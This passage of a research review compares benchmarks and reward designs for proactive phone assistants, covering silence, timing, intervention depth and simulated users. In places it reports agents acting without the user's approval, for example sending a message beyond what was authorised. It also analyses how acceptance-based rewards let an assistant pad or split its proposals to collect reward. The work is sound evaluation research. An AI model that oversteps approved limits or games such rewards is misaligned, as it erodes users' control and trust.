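A model that never suggests anything has a perfect restraint score of 100%, but its F1 score is 0, so its final score is also 0. Among models run without special software, GPT-5.2 found the most real needs, at 83%. But its restraint score was 31%, which corresponds to about eight false suggestions per empty sequence, and its final score was 12.8 out of 100. The best combination of model and software scored 28.1, with fewer than two false suggestions per empty sequence. People scored 90.4, though they took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

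The irrelevant screens caused most of the wrong suggestions. When GPT-5.2 ran with software that kept track of the user's tasks, 92% of its suggestions were correct on sequences without these screens, but only 51% were correct on the same sequences with them. The share of real needs it found hardly changed. A test made up only of clean, purposeful episodes would not have revealed this problem.

### What human judges object to

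Both of these tests fix in advance when help is right. In the study described earlier, Pei and colleagues let human annotators decide. The responses they judged came from HALO-Arena, a set of simulated apps, databases and files belonging to 50 invented people.

Its 400 scenarios cover four types of need:

- A dependency is something missing that a future activity will require, such as supplies for a trip.
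- A blockage is an activity that has started and cannot continue.
- A risk is a bad outcome that has not happened yet.
- An opportunity is an optional benefit, and nothing goes wrong if the person misses it.

Each scenario unfolds over four to six events and is designed to include at least one point when helping would be too early and a later one when it would be too late. An agent may look things up without limit. It then does nothing, alerts the person, prepares something such as a draft, or takes an action with outside effects, such as sending a message or making a payment.

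Annotators accepted between 54% and 56% of responses for each of the four types of need. The differences between models were much larger. All figures in the table are shares of a model's 800 responses, and one response can have both a timing error and a scope error.

| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Too late | Too little | Too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
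| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
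| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 18.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude, did nothing in almost a third of cases. Annotators approved about three quarters of Gemini's silences and almost four fifths of Claude's. Qwen 3.5 9B also stayed silent fairly often, but annotators approved only about half of its silences, so a high rate of silence doesn't by itself show good judgement.

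The comparison between the two Gemini models is the best evidence here for scoring silence. According to the published rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave acceptable help 416 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 401 times. Pro also intervened unacceptably 353 times, compared with 158 for Flash, and had only 30 approved silences to Flash's 182. Counting only acceptable help would put Pro slightly ahead. An acceptance rate would also reflect the unacceptable interventions, but it would leave out the approved silences.

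An agent that always did nothing would do much worse here than in KnowU-Bench. Annotators approved silence at 182 (23%) of the moments on which Flash was tested, and they would presumably approve this agent's silence at least at those moments. They would reject it wherever they had marked silence as wrong, and probably also wherever they had accepted help, so they would approve at most about 43% of its silences.

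Pei and colleagues criticize earlier tests for relying on automated scores and yes-or-no verdicts, which reveal little about why a response failed. They also warn against interpreting any error rate on its own. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, never wrongly did nothing, but it did nothing in only three of 800 responses.

Their more detailed labels do help developers see whether to make the assistant say more or do less, which a plain "rejected" would not show. Among responses that came at the right time but still failed, more than half of the reminders offered too little help, often because they lacked a detail the agent could have looked up, while three quarters of the actions went too far. In one scenario, the person had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent just those two words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the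 same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive.

The human verdicts also have limits. Each response received only one, so the data don't show how often annotators would disagree. The annotators had broadly similar backgrounds and were judging responses meant for other people. According to the paper, a borderline response could please one user and bother another. The evaluation also doesn't measure the effects of repeated interruptions, because each response starts from a fresh copy of the phone.

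### Help over several days

Annoyance and trust build up over time, so Oh and colleagues built a test that runs for longer. Proactivity-Gym has ten scenarios of seven to ten simulated days, with subjects such as travel, shopping and research. They score three objectives:

- Task capability is the ability to notice what the user needs and do the work correctly.
- Temporal allocation is the ability to do work at a suitable time, given deadlines and whatever else needs the user's attention or computing power.
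- Trust is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it.

Trust cannot be observed directly, so the main score for it uses intervention depth, or how far the agent goes on its own. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something, or act without asking. Each user comes in three versions: a "Reviewer" who wants to approve every change, a "Planner" who allows some preparation, and an "Operator" who lets the agent carry out certain actions alone. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent chose the depth the user wanted.

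For temporal allocation, each scenario contains one moment when two tasks compete. In the shopping scenario, the user has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing a monitor purchase takes 10 minutes, and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty at any time in the next 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase now and put off the warranty.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models with up to three harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. They ran each of the 23 resulting configurations 90 times. Claude Opus 5 was the best model, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for task capability, 51.7% for temporal allocation and 52.4% for intervention depth. No other model averaged above 20% for temporal allocation.

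That result makes the agents look worse than they are, because they got credit only if they both picked the urgent task and explicitly put off the other one. They picked the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly put off the other in only 11%. An agent that left the warranty until Sunday without saying so would score zero, although many users would be happy with that.

Across individual runs, task capability correlated at 0.31 with temporal allocation and 0.34 with intervention depth. Oh and colleagues conclude that doing the task better does not reliably bring better timing or better judgement about how far to intervene. They are probably right about intervention depth. The evidence is weaker for temporal allocation, which was scored pass or fail, because only about 10% of runs passed and such a lopsided split limits how high the correlation can be. Even if the runs that passed had been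 exactly the most capable ones, the correlation would have been only around 0.6.

The depth results suggest that assistants can also do too little. When the user had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. In KnowU-Bench and HALO-Arena, by contrast, most failures came from doing too much or acting too soon. The tests differ in many ways, so both findings can be true. Models may raise a matter quickly but then wait for another confirmation before finishing it. A developer who heard only that agents are too proactive might make them even less likely to carry out delegated actions.

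### What thirty people thought of early help and unapproved actions

The strongest argument for scoring timing and trust comes from a study by Oh and colleagues. Thirty students and professionals, all familiar with language models, read 14 scenarios and judged the assistant from the user's point of view.

In three scenarios, the assistant could either help immediately or wait for idle time, when the user was away and did not need the computing power. As mentioned earlier, users accepted correct help that competed with their current work 26.7% of the time, and idle-time help that needed correcting 97.8% of the time. When the study offered the same help at both times, acceptance was 67.7 percentage points higher during idle time, at about 94%, so timing explains almost all of the difference between the first two rates.

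However, these scenarios made early help very unattractive. In one, the user is finishing a job application before a deadline and has 10 points of AI allowance left, of which the application needs 8. The assistant offers to write up the user's work history for a later application, which would use 6. Refusing is the only sensible answer, and the reason has little to do with being interrupted. A milder comparison, in which immediate help took only ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, is more informative about ordinary phone use. There, 64.4% still preferred to get help during idle time, which is a clear preference but a far smaller one. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that users cannot correct an assistant working overnight if it goes in the wrong direction.

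Participants read four stories, each covering a week, including the language-class case described earlier. They rated their trust in the assistant on a five-point scale after days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant's work was correct throughout, and only its intervention depth varied. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the assistant went against the user's wishes after respecting them, but rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them.

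In the stories with a single lapse in the middle, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the assistant's last action 4.71 for appropriateness. A test that scored each action separately would have given the assistant high marks on the last day and missed the lasting loss of trust.

Most participants would put up with unnecessary questions to get more complete work, but not with unapproved actions. They chose between an assistant that did complete work at the wrong intervention depth and one that missed a few details but had the right depth. They chose the less complete assistant in 68.3% of cases when the user had asked to approve every change, but in only 15.0% when the user had told the assistant to go ahead without asking. This supports PARE's rule that the assistant must always ask first, at least as a default.

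The drop in trust would probably be a different size in everyday use. The user in these stories had given an explicit order and repeated it the day before the assistant ignored it. Most phone owners never spell out such rules, and they might hardly notice a harmless calendar entry they hadn't approved. Participants also read about the events of a week in less than an hour instead of living through them.

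### The cost of more scores

Defenders of the two simpler measures can reply that a long list of scores makes it hard to say which assistant is better. Oh and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of their three objectives, but someone has to choose the weights. When they moved Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw, task capability rose by 4.6 points and temporal allocation by 21.1, while agreement on intervention depth fell by 3.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a user minds an assistant that oversteps.

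This problem is often smaller in practice than it sounds. In that example, OpenClaw would rank first unless intervention depth counted almost seven times as much as each of the other two scores. In HALO-Arena, the two models with the highest number of acceptable responses also had the fewest premature and the fewest excessive ones. The additional scores there seldom change which model is best, and mainly show what the other models do wrong.

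The objection to language models as judges is more serious. Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged temporal allocation in Proactivity-Gym. Qwen gave credit in 12.5% of runs and Gemini in 7.9%. They agreed on 89.7% of decisions, but mostly because both denied credit in the large majority of runs. The published figures imply that both gave credit in about 5% of runs, a third of the runs that at least one of them credited. But they ranked the 23 configurations in much the same order, so the scores are better for comparing agents than for measuring how good each one is.

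The same two judges also rated how much a user would trust the agent, but their ratings seem to reflect task capability more than trust. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with task capability and only 0.23 with whether the agent had respected the user's preferred depth. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the wrong depth almost half the time, a mistake for which the human participants marked assistants down sharply. A trust score of this kind adds little to a task score and may give developers false reassurance.

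The first attempt to remedy this by training a judge on human verdicts had little success. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 7,600 of their annotated responses, and its agreement with the human verdicts on 400 others rose from 48.5% to 56.0%. Annotators had accepted about 55% of all responses, so a judge that accepted everything would probably have done almost as well. Training also made the model worse at identifying the type of error. Larger models may do better, but for now HALO-Arena's detailed labels require human judges, which makes the test expensive to repeat for every new assistant.

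Timing is also hard to score because there may be no single right moment to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which studies assistants in group chats, criticizes earlier tests for marking only one moment as correct. Its own test varies only the timing of a fixed contribution and compares the result with the judgements of the people in the chat. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids this question by limiting how much of the user's attention an agent can use for each task. It then evaluates how the agent uses that attention, on the principle that some interruptions demand more of it than others.

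These objections apply least to silence. If a scenario contains nothing for an assistant to do, a program can count the assistant's proposals without a language model judging whether they were good. PARE's scenarios cannot test whether an assistant stays silent in this situation, because each gives the user a goal. Nathani and colleagues could add episodes in which the user only scrolls through old messages while advertising emails arrive. Their software can already send such emails. Every proposal in these episodes would be a false alarm, and phone owners would easily understand a score given as false alarms per hour.

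## Does a simulated user's answer predict a real user's?

PARE's acceptance rate depends on which language model simulates the phone's owner and on how strict the model's instructions are. A rate of 70% is evidence about real owners only if the model tends to accept the proposals that people would accept.

A simulated user can accept proposals at the same rate as real users without predicting which ones real users accept. Suppose each group accepts 70% of an assistant's proposals, but their answers are unrelated. They would agree on 58% of the proposals, with both accepting 49% and both rejecting 9%. Real users would have accepted 70% of the proposals that the simulated user rejected.

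Ranking assistants requires less accuracy from the simulated user, which can be much too strict or too lenient as long as the assistant that people would accept most often also comes first in the simulation.

### Three models in the owner's role

Nathani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3 4B as simulated users. Each model interacted with four assistants in 50 scenarios, with four runs per scenario. The margins in the table are standard errors across the four runs.

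| Assistant | Acceptance, GPT-5-mini as user | Acceptance, Claude as user | Acceptance, Qwen as user | Success, GPT-5-mini as user | Success, Claude as user | Success, Qwen as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% ± 2.4 | 49.5% ± 1.1 | 80.0% ± 2.9 | 45.5% ± 2.2 | 26.0% ± 2.4 | 36.5% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% ± 1.4 | 34.7% ± 1.2 | 77.0% ± 1.8 | 37.0% ± 2.4 | 25.0% ± 2.9 | 36.5% ± 2.6 |
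| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% ± 4.5 | 32.9% ± 2.1 | 74.6% ± 3.5 | 35.0% ± 2.4 | 26.0% ± 1.8 | 44.5% ± 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% ± 2.5 | 23.9% ± 0.8 | 76.4% ± 4.2 | 20.0% ± 1.4 | 13.5% ± 2.1 | 11.5% ± 1.0 |

The paper's conclusion that the assistants rank in the same order whichever model plays the user is nearly right for acceptance. Claude came first and GPT-5 second with all three users. Gemini and Qwen swapped places when Qwen played the user, but that user accepted about three quarters of every assistant's proposals, and such small differences between assistants could be due to chance.

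The ranking of assistants by task success depended on which model simulated the user. Claude led Gemini by 10.5 points when GPT-5-mini simulated the user but trailed it by 8 when Qwen did. When Claude simulated the user, the top three assistants were within one point of each other. Only Qwen kept the same rank, finishing last with every simulated user.

Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is:

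*√(first standard error² + second standard error²)*

This gives a standard error of 3.3 points for Claude's lead and 2.8 for Gemini's, about a third of each lead. But as in the main results, these standard errors don't account for the choice of scenarios. Including it raises the standard error of Claude's 45.5% from about two points to about six. The reversal is probably real for these scenarios, but it might not appear with another 50.

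Nathani and colleagues also report no sign that a model favours itself when it plays both assistant and user, because Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every user. But Claude could be the best assistant and still favour itself. Its lead over GPT-5 was largest when Claude was also the user, at 15 points, compared with 9 with GPT-5-mini as the user and 3 with Qwen. This doesn't prove favouritism, because a stricter user may separate assistants more clearly, but the data don't rule it out.

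It is hard to tell whether the Claude user rejected only unhelpful suggestions or useful ones too. Assuming every episode ran for ten turns, GPT-5 received about 194 acceptances per 100 episodes from the GPT-5-mini user and 75 from the Claude user, but it reached only 12 fewer goals with the Claude user. Most of GPT-5-mini's extra acceptances therefore seem to have achieved little. But when Claude was the assistant, it received about 50 fewer acceptances from the Claude user and reached 20 fewer goals.

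The paper defends GPT-5-mini as the default simulated user because its answers distinguish the assistants well enough to compare them. That is useful for a benchmark, but a simulated user can do this without answering as a real person would. If anything, a stricter simulated user would be closer to the JetBrains developers, who engaged with about half of the offers at best, although those offers concerned code.

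### People in the simulated customer's place

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of PARE's simulated users with real users. The closest evidence comes from τ-bench, where a simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or a booking.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and kept GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Most groups had about 40 participants, and each participant completed four of the 18 tasks in a chat window.

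The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants, close to its average of 50% with simulated customers. Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in these averages. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average gap across all levels of simulated success, weighted by the number of human attempts, was 15.1 points.

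That figure probably overstates the problem. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks failed by chance and would have gone better on another try with any customer, human or simulated. The levels were also unstable, with 11 of the 18 tasks moving to a different level after a small change to the simulated customer's prompt.

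The differences between groups are more convincing, because they don't depend on these levels. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the Black speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. Asking the simulated customers to be less polite made them better stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians and Kenyans, but worse ones for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians, so a single prompt is unlikely to suit every group.

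Dialect probably matters less in PARE, because the user answers a proposal by choosing "accept" or "reject", so the assistant never has to interpret a typed reply. The finding about user errors applies more easily. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They attributed 62% of the human failures to the customer alone, compared with 40% of the simulated failures. People misunderstand instructions or follow only part of them. PARE's simulated user has its goal in its prompt throughout the episode, whereas a real owner may have partly forgotten why they picked up the phone.

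Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 τ-bench tasks as users and tested 31 models in the same role, including GPT-5-mini, PARE's default user model. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could measure how well people predict other people. Their index combines behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent, and a perfect match with people scores 100. People scored 92.7, the best model 76.0 and GPT-5-mini 71.5.

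GPT-5-mini reproduced task results well, with an average error of 10.2 points, while the groups of people differed from each other by 8.1. Its reactions to the agent's mistakes were much less like people's, scoring 68.7 compared with 93.5 for people. Simulated customers tended to change their approach quietly when a person would have objected. These results are fairly reassuring about success rates, but less so about acceptance rates, which depend on the user objecting at the right moments.

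### Saying no

People in these studies were role-playing. A participant told to return a lamp will not decide halfway through to keep it. PARE's simulated user also starts with an assigned goal, so comparing it with role-players would not capture the moments when real people lose interest.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 sales conversations between a language model and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a simulator received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones, by 0.09 points for customers who eventually bought and by 0.40 points for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted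 in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. The simulator mostly replaced refusals with further deliberation, not with purchases.

Part of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator. Customers who write "no thanks" are less likely to buy, so the non-buyers are selected partly for their negative replies. A simulator that sees only the conversation so far can't predict exactly who will write one. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its overall bias fell to a fifth of its previous size, and it began to underrate the buyers. Chen concludes that prompting doesn't solve the problem, but the new prompt may have fixed most of it, because even an accurate simulator would overrate non-buyers and underrate buyers.

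This offers some support for PARE's strict instructions, which could bring the average acceptance rate closer to that of real people. It also suggests that a real owner might have refused some of the proposals that PARE's simulated user leaves unanswered.

A simulated user may refuse as often as real people do, but for different reasons. Huang (2026, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*) examined real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, writing the next message in their place, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

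Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if a judging model considered the assistant correct and 49% if not. People pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. Luna sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closer to people in distinguishing challenges from endorsements, but they pushed back at least about twice as often as people.

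The numbers for arguments about beliefs don't transfer directly to offers on a phone. But a simulated user like Luna would probably catch a wrong meeting time in a proposal that a hurried person would approve, and might accept a correct proposal that a person would find presumptuous. The direction of the error also varies between tests, so no single correction factor would turn simulated acceptance rates into human ones. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants in interactive worlds, 17.1% of simulated users' remarks corrected the assistant, compared with 21.4% of people's, though with only 154 human remarks, that difference could be chance.

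### Training a simulator on human conversations

Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to play the user. Their larger model, with 9 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they rewarded it for its performance on a range of simulation tasks, including one that required it to show 13 awkward habits at suitable moments, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

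In the paper's τ-bench tests, GPT-5.5 as the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. Small models without special training made the tasks too hard, lowering success by about 15 points. The average error across difficulty levels was 6.9 points with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS model as the customer and 18.8 points with GPT-5.5. The same measure between groups of people was 8.1 points.

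On this measure, the model predicted people's results about as well as other people did, although it didn't sound especially human. It scored 51.8 for communication style, below GPT-5.5's 55.2 and far below the 87.4 for people. A simulated user can evidently make a task about as hard as people do without writing like them. This is encouraging for PARE, where the user hardly writes to the assistant.

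Still, nobody trained or tested MIMESIS on whether users accept unrequested offers. A phone version would need records of people's answers to such offers and of what was on their screens. More human data may not be enough, since it barely improved the judge that Pei and colleagues trained on human verdicts.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Oh and colleagues' Proactivity-Gym uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to answer requests for approval. Each request must list the agent's proposed actions. The rules approve, decline or defer the request based on those actions, the simulated time, the user's type, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. Qwen 3.8 27B only puts the decision into words. The software checks permissions against the recorded decision, so the model can't authorize an action by mistakenly writing that the user agrees.

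In the shopping scenario, for example, the "Reviewer" must approve a £160 order and the "Operator" has already allowed it, but both must approve a later refund claim. While the user is asleep, messages don't arrive and requests receive no decision.

These rules make the simulated user's strictness explicit. The same request in the same circumstances always gets the same decision, and a developer can trace each refusal to a rule. Flattering or pushy wording has no effect, which matters if developers train an agent against the simulated user, because the agent may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

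The drawback of fixed rules is that the simulated user can approve only actions the rules cover, so an original and useful idea fails. The user also treats clear and confusing explanations the same if the list of actions is the same, although real people would care about the difference. PARE's user can judge any proposal in any scenario and reacts to vague wording, but its standards change with the model. Fixed rules are better for testing whether an agent respects stated limits, and a model that decides freely is better for testing open-ended offers. Neither has been checked against people's answers to the same requests, since the 30 participants in Oh and colleagues' study judged written scenarios.

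Combining the two might work better than either alone. A language model could rate how relevant, specific and well timed an offer is, and a formula fitted to human answers could turn those ratings into a probability of acceptance. The simulated user's strictness would then be based on human answers rather than on capitalized instructions in a prompt.

### A human study for phone assistants

PARE's developers could start by showing people proposals they have already recorded. Participants would see what the simulated user saw, including its goal, the open screen and the shortened notifications, and would accept, reject or keep looking. Several people should answer each proposal, because a simulated user can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Claude and Gemini 3 Flash in the main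 results, the developers would need about 250 proposals from each assistant. The main experiments produced more than enough.

People should also play whole episodes with the same apps and assistants, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did on τ-bench. A real user might give the assistant different clues than the simulated user does, which would change what the assistant proposes. Separate groups playing the same scenarios would again show how much people differ.

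A decisive test would have to run on people's own phones, with their own goals. Each owner would use two assistants in alternating weeks. Whenever an assistant made an offer, a simulated user running on the phone would receive the same information and record its answer before the owner responded. Owners would also need to explain why they ignored some of the offers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) points out that silence may mean rejection, distraction, low urgency or a preference the user has not yet put into words. It also observes that many people don't yet have a stable idea of how a proactive assistant should behave, so the study should last long enough for their answers to settle.

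The simulated user should rank the two assistants as the owners do, and should predict individual answers better than a program that always guesses the more common answer. If it got only the ranking right, it would still be useful for choosing between assistants, but it would be a poor source of per-step rewards, which depend on getting each answer right.

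## How acceptance and success can be combined in one reward

Training an assistant usually requires reducing each episode to a single number, but PARE produces two rewards. The terminal reward is 1 for a fulfilled goal, and the per-step reward is +1 for each accepted proposal and −1 for each rejected one. Nathani and colleagues suggest that future training on both might help small models catch up with large ones, but they don't specify how to weight the two rewards.

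They also measure acceptance as a rate, but their reward is a sum that grows with every accepted proposal. The measure and the reward can therefore favour different assistants.

Rewarding success alone often gives a weak assistant nothing to learn from. Gemma 3 4B failed all four attempts at 92% of PARE's scenarios, so a method that learns by comparing attempts would find no difference between them. Adding acceptance to the reward can help because the user's answers come earlier and vary more. *ProActor* (2026), which trains agents to schedule tasks proactively, found that rewards for whole episodes missed too much of what the agent did along the way, and argues for combining them with rewards for single turns.

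### Adding the two rewards

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

*J = S + b × (accepted − rejected)*

Here *S* is the terminal reward, and *b* is the value of an accepted proposal compared with a completed goal.

PARE's published figures are enough to estimate the average *J* for each assistant. If every episode runs for ten turns, Claude 4.5 Sonnet makes about 1.28 proposals per episode. The user immediately accepted 72.1% of them and rejected 7.8%, so the average reward was 0.643 per proposal and 0.82 per episode. The table leaves out deferred proposals.

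| Assistant | Success | Proposals per episode | Net reward per proposal | Net reward per episode | J if b = 0.05 | J if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.420 | 1.28 | 0.643 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.421 | 1.91 | 0.468 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.374 | 2.81 | 0.567 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.185 | 2.05 | 0.422 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 1.05 |

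Claude reached more goals than GPT-5, and the user accepted a larger share of its proposals. GPT-5 nevertheless gets the higher score once

*b > (0.420 − 0.374) / (1.59 − 0.82) ≈ 0.06*

At that weight, a completed goal is worth about 17 accepted proposals. A developer who valued a goal at only ten accepted proposals would be training assistants to behave more like GPT-5 than like Claude. Given the standard errors of the two success rates, the crossover weight could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.08. Including deferred proposals that the user answered later lowers the estimate slightly, to about 0.05.

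GPT-5 scores highest because adding up the reward from each proposal favors models that make more proposals. Its proposals earn less on average than Claude's, but it makes more than twice as many. Even Qwen earns slightly more than Claude from the user's answers, though it reaches fewer than half as many goals.

Using the average reward per proposal instead of the sum would put Claude ahead of GPT-5 at every weight, but rates have the opposite fault. Suppose the user has accepted *a* of an assistant's *n* proposals, and the assistant is considering another with a chance *p* of acceptance. The new proposal raises the expected rate only if

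*(a + p) / (n + 1) > a / n, which means p > a / n*

An assistant with an acceptance rate of 78% would lower its score by making a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance. As its acceptance rate rises, it has to withhold a larger number of useful proposals to keep its score from falling.

### When a proposal pays

A developer can discourage useless proposals by charging for them. Suppose an acceptance earns 1, a rejection costs *c*, and every proposal costs *k* for the interruption, whatever the answer. If the user accepts with probability *p* and otherwise rejects, the expected reward for a proposal is:

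*p − (1 − p) × c − k*

This is positive when

*p > (c + k) / (1 + c)*

Under PARE's per-step reward, the rejection penalty *c* is 1 and the interruption penalty *k* is 0, so a proposal has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 50%. Raising *k* to 0.5 raises this threshold to 75%, as does raising *c* to 3 with *k* still at 0. The rule has the same form as Horvitz's threshold for acting, with rewards in place of utilities.

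The makers of the code editor Cursor have used such a rule with real users. Its Tab feature, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. The expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Dividing both rewards by 0.75 gives *c* = 1/3, for which the formula above gives the same threshold. With a more complicated version of this reward, they trained a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers have fewer suggestions to read but accept about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

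On PARE, penalizing every interruption would work better than penalizing rejections more heavily, because users leave many proposals unanswered and PARE's reward doesn't penalize those. Gemma's user immediately accepted only 16.0% of its proposals but rejected only 6.4%, so the average proposal still earned a small positive reward. A penalty of 0.1 per interruption would make that reward negative. Similarly, Claude's total reward from the user's answers catches up with GPT-5's when the penalty per interruption is about 0.5, whereas without an interruption penalty, the penalty per rejection would have to be about 8.

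A proposal can also help to complete the goal, and this changes the threshold. Suppose that an accepted proposal leads to a completed goal 40% of the time, and that the goal is otherwise missed. With PARE's +1 and −1, a proposal then pays if

*0.4p + b × (2p − 1) > 0, which means p > b / (0.4 + 2b)*

If *b* is 1, the threshold is 42%. If *b* is 0.05, small enough to keep GPT-5 behind Claude, the threshold falls to 10%, and the assistant gains by making offers the user will refuse nine times out of ten. A single weight can't stop the assistant both from collecting acceptances and from pestering the user.

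The obvious remedy is to set the prices separately. The developer could pay nothing for acceptance, because a useful accepted proposal already earns its reward through *S*, and charge for rejections and interruptions:

*J = S − 0.3 × rejected − 0.05 × proposals*

With an accepted proposal again worth 0.4 of a goal, these penalties put the threshold at 50%. On PARE's results, Claude then scores highest at 0.33, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.24 and GPT-5 at 0.17. Qwen scores just below zero, so its user would have been no worse off with an assistant that never made a proposal. The drawback is that a weak assistant hardly ever succeeds at the start of training, so it would mostly receive penalties, and the quickest way to avoid them is to stop making proposals.

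### One task, three proposals

Splitting help into smaller pieces raises the sum of acceptances as well as the acceptance rate. An assistant that asks separately about each of three expensive apartments earns three acceptances instead of one for the same final list. If *b* is 0.1, the total reward rises from 1.1 to 1.3.

An interruption penalty below 1 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the penalty is 0.2 per proposal, one accepted proposal earns 0.8 and three earn 2.4, still three times as much. If the penalty is 1, an accepted proposal earns nothing, so the developer has little reason to keep the bonus.

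*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how bonuses that an agent can earn at every step may favour longer episodes or a later finish. A one-time bonus avoids this build-up but can still change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the assistant gets 1 for success and 0.5 if the user accepts any offer. An easy, fairly pointless offer with a 90% chance of acceptance and a 20% chance of leading to success has an expected reward of 0.65. A more ambitious offer with a 50% chance of acceptance and a 35% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.60, so the assistant would learn to make the easy offer.

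Some researchers score the conversation as a whole instead of counting proposals. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), the simulated user makes one decision at the end, and the agent gets +1 if the user accepts and −1 if not. This reward suits a conversation with a single decision, but a phone assistant may make several unrelated offers in a day.

Another option is to divide a fixed final reward among the turns, so that three proposals share the reward that one would have received. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares several ways of dividing it, including random weights and weights chosen by a language model that reads the conversation. Cursor's developers instead take the size of each suggestion into account, which should also reduce the reward gained by splitting a suggestion into small pieces.

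### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

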